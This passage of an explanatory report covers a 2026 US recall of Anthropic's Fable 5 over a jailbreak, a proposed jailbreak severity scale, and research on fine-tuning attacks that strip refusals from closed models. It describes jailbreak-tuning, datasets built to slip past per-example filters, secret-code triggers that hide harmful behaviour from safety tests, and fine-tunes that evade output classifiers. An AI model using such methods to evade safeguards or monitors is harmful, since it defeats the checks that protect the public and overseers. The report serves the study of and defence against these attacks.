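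At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies this as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a specific company needs an export licence. US export rules also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

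Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Lutnick answered "That's the point" when Amodei told him the model would have to come down.

Two weeks later, on June 26, the Commerce Department allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to tell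 officials quickly about significant jailbreaks. Lutnick cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", but Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that nobody had explained which changes or promises had satisfied him.

### What the two sides disagreed about

The government was concerned about the model behind the safeguards. Anthropic had called the jailbreak minor, but Sacks argued that a jailbreak that let people use a "cyber weapon" could hardly be minor. New Kerala (2026) quotes his response to Anthropic: "That is not what the trusted partner and the USG believe." An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because none exceeded Mythos's level.

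Lutnick's letter gave no technical argument for this view. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI, the government's AI testing body, as the office that makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The order is hard to understand if CAISI already thought this about the old safeguards on June 12, though CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards.

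Anthropic mainly argued that Amazon's technique gave attackers nothing new. The company ran weaker models on the same material, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic also objected that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier company could release anything.

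The comparison is good evidence about the answers in Amazon's paper, but weaker evidence about the technique. Amazon's test code contained flaws that weaker models could find, so the test couldn't show whether the same request would have got Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-level model can. Thezvi, who thinks there was no jailbreak at all, makes this objection by analogy, saying that a bear getting out of its cage is still a problem even if it eats only some flowers.

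He also proposes an experiment to settle the question. It would use real, unpatched software with a flaw that Mythos has found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. People who don't know where the flaw is would attack the software, some using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique and others using the weaker models. If the Fable 5 group does no better, the technique gives no uplift. This is a much better test than rerunning Amazon's examples, because the stronger model has a known advantage on this task.

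Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Moussouris said the technique wasn't a bypass, because finding flaws, fixing them and testing the fixes is what defenders do every day. She is well informed, having run vulnerability programmes at Microsoft and sat on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic chose her to read the paper, though she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). Other security professionals signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the controls. The letter shows how much they valued the models for defence, but they hadn't read the paper, so it adds no evidence about the technique.

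Moussouris also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. She was right that defenders would be worse off, since the new classifier blocks more harmless requests. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which could find every flaw described in Amazon's paper, so the fix hinders attackers only if the technique could have found flaws that Opus 4.8 cannot. Anthropic says it found none, and thezvi's experiment would test whether it could have.

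### A scale for rating jailbreaks

Much of this argument was about the word "serious", which the industry had not agreed how to define. After the recall, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its five levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes.

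| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One flaw only | Many different targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work is it to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
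| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | It is public, or easy enough to guess |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, though, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is. Assessors can raise the provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it because the provider has no quick fix, or because the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from the ends of the scale. Anthropic rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and getting a model to reproduce a database attack found in common tutorials as CJS-0.

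Anthropic's most useful example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used by a huge number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Suppose somebody had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large, but if the technique worked only on this flaw, it would have scored zero for breadth, which would have lowered the total. The assessor could then have raised the level, because the rules make an exception for a new, critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

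Suppose that somebody jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The flaw is still dangerous, since attackers can use it against any machine that nobody has updated, but the jailbreak no longer adds to the danger.

The rating of Amazon's technique depends heavily on the first axis. On Anthropic's evidence, it would be CJS-0. If thezvi's experiment showed that the technique could find flaws no other model can, it would probably rate near the top, because almost anyone could think of asking a model to fix some code and the request would work on many kinds of flaw. The scale wouldn't have ended the dispute in June, but both sides would have known from it which test to run.

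Anthropic counts other companies' public models among the existing tools when it scores a jailbreak, so a company that releases a strong model with weak safeguards lowers the scores for jailbreaks of other companies' models. This is fair if the weak safeguards are permanent, as with a model people have already downloaded, but less fair if the model is closed, because its provider could tighten the safeguards later. Kimi K2.7 is therefore a better comparison for Anthropic's case than GPT-5.5, because Moonshot publishes its models' weights.

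Software security has used a similar scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), for nearly two decades. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) cites research finding that companies that chose which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone did no better than if they had chosen at random. The score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected machine does. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can act on a company's live systems than in one that answers customers' questions. Resilient Cyber also objects to AI companies owning the standard for their own products, and would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit. The article's writer helped found OWASP's rival scoring project, but the conflict of interest he describes is real.

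CNAS proposed four axes a few days before Anthropic proposed its own. Three are close to Anthropic's. The fourth, whether a jailbreak works for a single reply, a conversation or a long autonomous task, seems worth adding because serious hacking usually takes many steps. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to reproduce reported jailbreaks, test them on many companies' models and match the response to the risk, so that the decision doesn't depend on a company's word or a phone call.

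### Treating access as an export

Export controls normally apply to things that leave a country, such as chips. Fable 5's users received only answers, while the weights stayed on servers. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the government was relying on powers never designed for models people reach through an API, and that the order was on "very shaky legal ground". Whether or not the order was legal, the government was right to treat access to a closed model as a way for its abilities to spread.

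A jailbreak still spreads less capability than a downloadable model does. Amazon's technique was extremely easy to use, but if Anthropic's tests are right, it gave people nothing they couldn't already get from Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also took Fable 5 offline less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, though users kept any answers they had got in the first three and a half days.

The recall cut off hundreds of millions of people from Fable 5, by Anthropic's count, in order to stop one jailbreak technique. The approved partners also lost Mythos 5 for at least two weeks, even though they had permission to use its hacking abilities and needed no jailbreak. The public may have gained very little protection from this. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group of having used the jailbreak, but it could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White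 House had never raised Chinese access in their talks about it. According to thezvi, The Verge later traced the concern to a separate incident some weeks earlier.

The recall was also not a government's standard response to a jailbreak. In April 2026 UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, a broader failure than anything Amazon reported, and the US government issued no such order. Officials would say GPT-5.5 was less dangerous. But they also had other grievances against Anthropic, and the jailbreak may have been an opportunity to issue the order rather than the main reason for it. The company was fighting the Pentagon in court and had angered security agencies by widening access to an earlier Mythos model. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched.

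The episode could make the next jailbreak harder to deal with. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in Nolan's article that AI companies may become less open with the government about their models. Outside researchers also have reason to be cautious. Amazon reported a weakness, and within two days of Jassy's call nobody could use a product it had helped fund. A company that fears the same result may tell fewer people what it finds.

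## How fine-tuning removes a closed model's safeguards

Amazon's researchers used the same Fable 5 as everyone else, so one new classifier could block their technique. A fine-tuning service instead gives each customer a private version of a model, trained further on the customer's own examples. If those examples weaken the model's refusals, the refusals stay weak for every later request.

### A fine-tuning job, step by step

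Most customers fine-tune a model for ordinary reasons, such as getting it to write in their company's style. They start by collecting examples. In OpenAI's format, each example is a short conversation made up of an instruction about how the model should behave, a user's message and the answer the customer wants.

The customer uploads the file and the provider screens it. In early 2025, OpenAI said it would reject a file with "too many examples" that broke its usage policies. By October it was rejecting a whole job if its filters flagged a single example, according to *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025).

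If the file passes, the provider trains the model on its own machines. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, describe this as looking for the change Δθ to the model's weights θ that minimises

−Σ log *p*(*aᵢ* | *sᵢ*, *uᵢ*; θ + Δθ)

Here *sᵢ*, *uᵢ* and *aᵢ* are the instruction, message and answer in example *i*. The total falls as the model becomes more likely to give the answers the customer wants. The formula has no term for preserving the model's refusals, so they remain only if training happens not to change them.

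The provider may then test the tuned model for safety, as OpenAI does. If the model passes, the customer can send it requests through the API. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the customer can only upload data and look at the model's answers. The provider can keep running its safety classifiers on the requests and answers, since fine-tuning doesn't switch off safeguards outside the model.

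### Ten examples for twenty cents

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with answers that complied. The job cost less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 different harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm. The share of answers given the worst rating rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. With 100 examples, it reached 91.8%.

After fine-tuning, the model explained more than the training examples could have taught it. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by some of the same researchers, concludes that the training removed the safeguards and exposed what the model could already do.

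OpenAI's screening did not stop any of this. The company's public moderation tool flagged only 21 of the 100 harmful answers, but GPT-4 classified all 100 examples as harmful, so better screening was already possible. Even that would not have been enough, because a second set of ten examples, none of which GPT-4 or the moderation tools flagged, still raised the rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3%.

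FAR.AI reported in 2025 that providers had improved their screening a lot and that Qi's attacks no longer worked. Qi's experiment is still good evidence of how little training it takes to undo refusals.

### Why refusals disappear before knowledge does

A model gets most of its knowledge from a long first stage of training on huge amounts of text. It learns to refuse in a much smaller stage afterwards. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that this later stage mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

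*p*(answer) = *p*(token 1) × *p*(token 2 | token 1) × *p*(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Refusal training makes a model very unlikely to begin a response by complying with a harmful request, but has much less effect on how the model continues once it has begun to comply. If fine-tuning makes a compliant opening likely again, the model can write the rest using information it learned before fine-tuning.

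A tuned model could also have stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested this on eight open-weight models. They fitted linear probes, the kind of tool Anthropic uses to screen traffic, to score how harmful each request looked from the model's activations. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to 138 versions of the models that they had fine-tuned on harmless data. For each version they calculated

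*d′* = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) ÷ spread of the scores

and divided it by the original model's *d′*, so that a result of 1 means the probe separates the two groups as well as before.

At the last token of the request, the probe result was between 0.97 and 1.13 for all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, its median was 0.87 in versions that still refused about as often as before and 0.38 in those that refused much less. The tuned models still contained the information that a request was harmful, but the signal had faded by the start of the answer. Cao and colleagues caution that the information a probe finds in a model may differ from the information the model uses.

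*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about what determines whether a model refuses. The researchers took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on just 100 harmless examples. The models then complied with up to 85.7% of harmful requests, while their accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. The researchers also swapped activations between an original model and its tuned version, one layer at a time, and found that the final layer had the most influence on refusal. Adding a fixed refusal-style opening halved the rate of harmful answers without any training, which fits the idea that the first few tokens of a response largely determine the rest.

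Guo and colleagues suggest that refusals are fragile because they depend on very few directions in the model's weights. They measured how much small changes to the weights affect the probability of the right answer. On average, a single direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. A change in that direction would therefore affect refusals much more than knowledge. After fine-tuning, sensitivity in one part of the final layer was 11.2 times higher for refusals but only 1.2 times higher for science questions. This result is weaker evidence about the cause, because the researchers measured it after fine-tuning had already damaged the refusals.

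Refusals are also fairly easy to restore. When Qi and colleagues added 100 examples of refusals to their 100 harmful ones, the rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. A provider could add such examples to every customer's fine-tuning job, but 23% is still far above the original model's 1.8%.

Researchers have also tried to train models so that fine-tuning can't remove their refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two such defences, and simple attacks that involved no fine-tuning still succeeded 16% to 96% of the time. One of those attacks needs direct access to the weights, so the result matters more for open-weight models than for fine-tuning services.

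### How harmless examples can weaken refusals

Customers can weaken a model's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. The rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% with Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% with Dolly.

The effect depends on the kind of data. Cao and colleagues counted a model's refusals as weakened if it complied with at least ten percentage points more of the harmful requests than before. In their main experiment, which trained only a small add-on to the model's weights, training on the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 runs, Dolly in 18 and a set of programming requests in 15. School maths problems and medical exam questions mostly had little effect. For example, Llama-3.1-8B refused to explain how to rob a bank before fine-tuning. It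 began to give a plan after training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, but still refused after the same amount of training on maths problems. Maths did weaken refusals in one model, OLMo-2-13B, so a provider can't assume that narrow data are safe.

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning removes safeguards. Some earlier work attributed this to a few training examples that happen to pull the weights away from refusing. Guo and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing the examples that conflicted most with refusals, those that conflicted least, and a random selection. All three did similar damage, so removing a few bad examples would probably not help much.

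In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) kept the questions in the Alpaca and Dolly datasets but replaced the answers with ones the model had written itself. Training on these answers damaged safety far less than training on the originals, which suggests that the cause is new content or a new style rather than the training process itself.

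The results also depend partly on chance. Cao and colleagues repeated each job three times with different random seeds, and the rate of harmful answers varied by up to 26 points for the same model and data. A single run is therefore poor evidence of a small change, but chance is very unlikely to explain a jump from 1.8% to 88.8%.

The evidence is much weaker for closed models than for open ones. Every open model that Fraser and colleagues tuned on the original datasets became more harmful. But when they tuned GPT-4o mini on harmless data through OpenAI's service, the tuned models were on average safer than the original. OpenAI's log of the job listed a safety evaluation, so the company was checking the result. It may also have protected the model's refusals in ways customers couldn't see.

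Fine-tuning on harmless data is a weak way to remove a model's safeguards. Even in 2023, it had much less effect than fine-tuning on harmful examples. Its main advantage for a misuser is that the data are hard to screen out. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out that filters look for explicitly harmful content, which these examples don't contain.

### FAR.AI's jailbreak-tuning study

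In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tested what a malicious customer could still do after providers had improved their screening. They used the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. The main tests covered GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and the mini version of each, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock, the cloud service that offered Claude, screened the uploaded data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

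The researchers mixed 100 harmful examples with harmless ones in each job, so that about 2% of the data was harmful. That was roughly the highest share that consistently got through screening. A job cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours.

In some fine-tuning jobs, the harmful examples were plain requests with answers. In jailbreak-tuning, the examples also train the model to comply with requests that use a particular jailbreak, which the attacker then uses when asking for help. The researchers scored answers to 60 harmful requests from 0 (useless) to 1 (as specific and convincing as possible). GPT-4o scored about 0.35 after training on plain harmful examples. The most effective kind of jailbreak-tuning scored at least 0.8 and came close to the maximum on every model. Several strong published jailbreaks, tried once each without fine-tuning, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash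 and below 0.5 on the other models.

The fine-tuned models lost little general ability. On 570 general-knowledge questions, three of the four OpenAI models did about as well as before, while GPT-4.1 mini did worse. Removing GPT-4.1's refusals took ten minutes of an engineer's time and less than an hour in total.

Murphy and colleagues conclude that a company releasing a model that customers can fine-tune is also releasing its "evil twin", a model with the same abilities and no safeguards. Their evidence that fine-tuning removes refusals is stronger than their evidence that the model keeps its abilities. They scored whether answers were specific and convincing, but didn't check whether they were correct. Their general-knowledge test doesn't measure how well a model would help with a weapon, and they didn't test long tasks such as breaking into a network. They acknowledge these limits and say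 that public tests of seriously harmful abilities could serve as instructions.

The study also suggests that limiting the share of harmful data protects some models much more than others. Because Vertex AI had no screening, the researchers could compare 2% harmful data with 100%. Going from 2% to 100% raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's score by about 50 points on a 100-point scale, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's by only 10 to 20, because 2% had already removed most of the newer model's refusals. On two small open-weight models, as few as ten harmful examples among 5,000 could remove almost all refusals.

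### The limit of checking one example at a time

Better filters would catch more of the harmful examples that FAR.AI used. But Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, show in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that "pointwise" detection, which judges each example separately, has a limit in principle. They built training sets in which each example looked like an ordinary exchange between a customer and a model. The harmful purpose lay in a pattern across the examples, which a pointwise filter can't detect. The tuned model's answers also looked harmless individually, so the same limit applies to filters that check answers separately.

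If an attacker's examples look just like an honest customer's, a pointwise filter, which checks each example separately, will flag about the same share of both. A stricter filter then blocks more honest customers without getting better at telling them from attackers. Rejecting a whole file over one flagged example blocks even more of them. If the filter wrongly flags one harmless example in 1,000, this rule will reject about 63% of honest files with 1,000 examples (1 − 0.999^1,000).

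Davies and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's service and tested it on multiple-choice questions about improvised explosives. It answered 98.4% correctly. The researchers then added their own monitors for harmful and suspicious exchanges. The monitors cut the scores of two earlier attacks to 16% and 34%, but the researchers' best attack still scored 96.7%.

This attack is stronger as a proof of principle than as a practical threat. An answer to a four-choice question conveys at most two bits of information, whereas a page of instructions contains thousands. The attack also used similar questions whose answers the researchers already knew. They describe a way to get free-form text but did not test it, and they say other attacks are more practical.

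A provider can also compare examples with each other, although Davies and colleagues expect this to be difficult with large datasets. The provider can test the finished model instead of judging the data, but an attacker can prepare for the test. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of requests on a standard test, but to 63.3% when they asked in a way they had trained it to respond to.

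Fine-tuning can also defeat safeguards outside the model. *Trojan-Speak* (Sel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers while losing less than 5% of its reasoning ability. Earlier attacks of this kind had reduced reasoning ability by more than 25%.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

An attacker who relies on jailbreak prompts has to get past the model's refusals with every request, while a fine-tuned model keeps complying until the provider notices and removes it, which matters most for long tasks. The fine-tuned model may also give better answers because it doesn't have to handle an elaborate prompt, although jailbreaks now reduce the strongest models' accuracy only slightly.

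Fine-tuning also exposes the attacker more than prompting does. The attacker needs an account with a payment method and has to give the provider the training file, which is evidence of the attack. A file of 100 harmful requests paired with compliant answers is much harder to explain innocently than a single flagged chat request. The provider can also rescan stored files when its filters improve, then close the account and delete the fine-tuned model.

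Fine-tuning services make a closed model's refusals nearly as easy to remove as an open model's, but the provider can still see what the customer does and stop it. Stanford HAI is therefore only partly right that these services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones.

The results also come mostly from old models.

| Study | Closed models in the main tests | Age in December 2026 |
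|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 3.5 years |
| Davies and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 29 to 31 months |
| Fraser and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 29 months |
| Murphy and colleagues | Seven models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-4.1 | 20 to 33 months |
| Sel and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 months |

Newer models probably have the same basic weakness, since the 2026 studies found it in several families of open-weight models. The strength of the effect is much harder to predict. Li and colleagues ran a range of fine-tuning attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and didn't rise or fall steadily with model size.

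The age of the models also limits what an attacker gains. GPT-4.1 is 20 months old, and open-weight models catch up with closed ones on hacking much faster than that. An attacker would get more help from a recent open-weight model with its refusals removed. A fine-tuning service shortens the protective lag only if it offers a model clearly ahead of the best open-weight ones.

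## Who can still fine-tune closed models, and what providers check

Most published attacks on fine-tuning services used OpenAI's, which the company is now closing. OpenAI opened the service in August 2023 and says thousands of organisations have used it to train hundreds of thousands of models.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI's *Deprecations* page sets out three steps for ending new fine-tuning jobs. On May 7, 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never run one. On July 2, it stopped accepting them from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027.

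Customers can keep using models they have already tuned until OpenAI retires the model underneath. OpenAI plans to retire tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini on October 23, 2026. As of August, it had set no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. It normally gives at least six months' notice, so tuned versions of those two should last until at least February 2027. Someone who tuned GPT-4.1 in 2025 to remove its refusals may still be using that model if OpenAI hasn't caught them.

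OpenAI says it is ending self-serve fine-tuning because customers need it less than they used to. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant also quoted by Sawers, agrees that fine-tuning works but takes too much time and money compared with the alternatives.

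Some customers suspected other motives. One guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power, in a thread on the company's forum titled *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Another thread, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes more of the email. None of the quoted passages mentions misuse, so the closure isn't evidence that OpenAI thought the service was dangerous.

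Whatever the motive, the closure makes the service harder to misuse, because a newcomer can no longer open an account and start a fine-tuning job. An attacker would need access to an organisation that already had tuned models and kept using them, either by working there or by taking over its account.

### What customers can still tune

Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud platform, Foundry, has extended fine-tuning while OpenAI withdraws it. On May 30, three weeks after OpenAI began its withdrawal, Microsoft (2026) announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 had moved from preview to general availability, though only for customers it approves. In February, it had already extended training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers, according to a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

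The table combines OpenAI's terms from August 2026 with the list in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* from May, updated for the later GPT-5 announcement.

| Closed model | Service | Who can start a job | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Microsoft | Existing customers | 29 to 31 months |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | 20 months |
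| GPT-4.1 (three sizes), o4-mini | Microsoft | Foundry customers | 20 months |
| GPT-5 | Microsoft | Approved customers | 16 months |

GPT-5 is the newest model in the table, and OpenAI plans to retire it from its own API on December 11, 2026. Open-weight models have caught up with it in general ability and in hacking, so someone who wants a model without refusals for misuse loses little by starting from open weights.

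In May 2026, Google still offered fine-tuning of its Gemini models and Amazon still offered it for Anthropic's Claude, according to Sawers, who doesn't name the versions. When FAR.AI ran its tests in 2025, the Claude model available for fine-tuning was Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024. If either company now lets ordinary customers fine-tune a model close to the frontier, fine-tuning matters much more to the protective lag than it appears to in the table.

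xAI and Mistral appear only at the edges of Microsoft's service. Microsoft sells xAI's Grok 4.3 but did not list it for fine-tuning in May, and the one Mistral model on the list, Ministral-3B, is far too small to be near the frontier.

Microsoft is also testing a more ambitious service, Frontier Tuning, which trains models on a business's real workflows. Microsoft (2026) announced it in June as a private preview available only through the company's own engineers, whom an attacker would have to deceive. Microsoft says the tuned models match GPT-5.4 at a tenth of the cost, according to The Decoder's *Build 2026* (2026). That claim is about business tasks, so it is weak evidence of what such a model could do for an attacker.

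### Screening the file and testing the model

OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes two checks on each fine-tuning job. An automated system screens the training file when the customer starts the job. Once a file passes, the customer can reuse it without waiting again. After training, OpenAI tests the new model in 13 categories of harm, including hate, violence, self-harm and "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts. Each category has its own pass mark, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many of its answers fail in any one category.

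None of the 13 categories is specifically about biological weapons or hacking. Requests about either could fall under "illicit", but so could questions about shoplifting. A model could therefore pass that category overall while failing on the few requests that matter most.

OpenAI also tells the customer which categories the model failed, which helps honest customers repair their datasets but gives attackers the same information. Microsoft's checks were similar in early 2025. Microsoft said its system rejected a file if it found harmful content above a set level of severity, named the type of harm and did not charge for the failed job. An attacker could therefore learn from failed files without paying, although each failure also gave Microsoft another reason to look at the account. If a file passed, the system tested the finished model for harmful answers before the customer could use it.

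OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets a minimum of ten training examples, which is all Qi and colleagues needed for their attack in 2023. Raising the minimum wouldn't help much, because an attacker can always add harmless examples to reach it.

The checks also stop honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer training GPT-4.1 mini to plan data analysis complained that a dataset that had once passed OpenAI's tests now failed with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent this. Customers in *Fine-tuning blocked* reported similar trouble with files they described as clean. Outsiders can't check those descriptions or work out an error rate from forum complaints, but the complaints suggest why a provider might hesitate to make its filters stricter.

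Vetting customers can also stop training data whose examples each look harmless, because a provider doesn't need to understand the data to turn away a customer it doesn't trust. Microsoft's approval requirement for GPT-5 is one such check, though the company didn't explain in its announcement what a customer has to show. OpenAI's remaining customers have a history with the service, which makes them easier to trust than strangers. Neither arrangement protects against someone who steals a trusted customer's account.

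Reinforcement fine-tuning, the method Microsoft offers for GPT-5, may also be harder to misuse than training on examples. The customer supplies questions and a grader, which scores the model's answers. The model tries each question several times, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI warns in its guide that this can't teach a task at which the model never succeeds. So if a model refused a request every time, there would be no successful answer to reward. The attacks in the previous section mostly used training on examples, so they don't test this inference from how the method works.

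### Agents that audit a finished job

A provider can also have an AI agent investigate each fine-tuning job before the customer gets the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini built such an agent from Claude Sonnet 4 (*Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, 2025). They could not use the stronger Claude Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to work with some of the material.

The agent can read the training file, get a summary of all of it, and question the model before and after training. It can run a standard test of 330 harmful requests and adapt that test to whatever it suspects. It can also write and run code. It then gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

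This lets the agent follow up on a suspicion, which a fixed test can't do. In one attack, the training data taught the model a secret code, and the model gave harmful answers only to requests written in that code. The agent worked out the code from the training data and used it to ask both the original and the tuned model a harmful question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the tuned one answered the question.

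Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless fine-tuning jobs. They had trained all 13 models through OpenAI's service, so all eight attacks had passed the checks OpenAI was using. In 20 audits of each model, the agent with all its tools flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious jobs and 1% of the audits of harmless ones. The standard test alone caught 19.4% at the same false-alarm rate, because many of the tuned models gave harmful responses only to particular prompts.

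The 56.2% figure is uncertain because there were only 100 audits of harmless jobs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% means one false alarm. When the researchers allowed none, the same agent's detection rate fell to 6.2%. Without the ability to run code, the agent detected only 4.2% at the 1% false-alarm rate, but at a 5% rate it detected about 60% with or without that ability. Evidently, one or two high scores for harmless jobs can change the result a lot. Five harmless jobs are also too few to represent the variety of a real service, although the researchers deliberately included difficult ones, such as training in a language with little available text.

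Combining audits worked better. The researchers gave the findings of ten audits to a supervising agent, which could investigate further before setting the final score. Using only the training file and questions to the two models, the supervising agent caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools caught 5.6%.

Some false alarms reflected a real weakening of the model's refusals, which ordinary training on the Alpaca dataset can cause. An agent may therefore be correct to rate such a model as risky, even if the customer meant no harm. An agent that is good at jailbreaking could also get harmful answers out of a normal model and wrongly attribute them to the fine-tuning.

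Even with these errors, flagged fine-tuning jobs are much easier to review than blocked chats. Suppose a provider gets 10,000 fine-tuning jobs, ten of them malicious. At the study's rates, the agent would catch five or six of the ten and wrongly flag about 100 legitimate jobs. Only about one flag in 19 would be correct, but a small team could review 106 files by hand, unlike the hundreds of thousands of chats blocked each day.

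A real attacker would do better against the agent than the average suggests, because they could choose the attack it is worst at catching. In this study, that attack was training on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model. The lists contain nothing visibly harmful. An attacker could also put text in the file to mislead the agent. The researchers' attempts to distract it failed, but they think a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. They conclude that the agent needs more work before providers can rely on it.

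### Services that tune open-weight models

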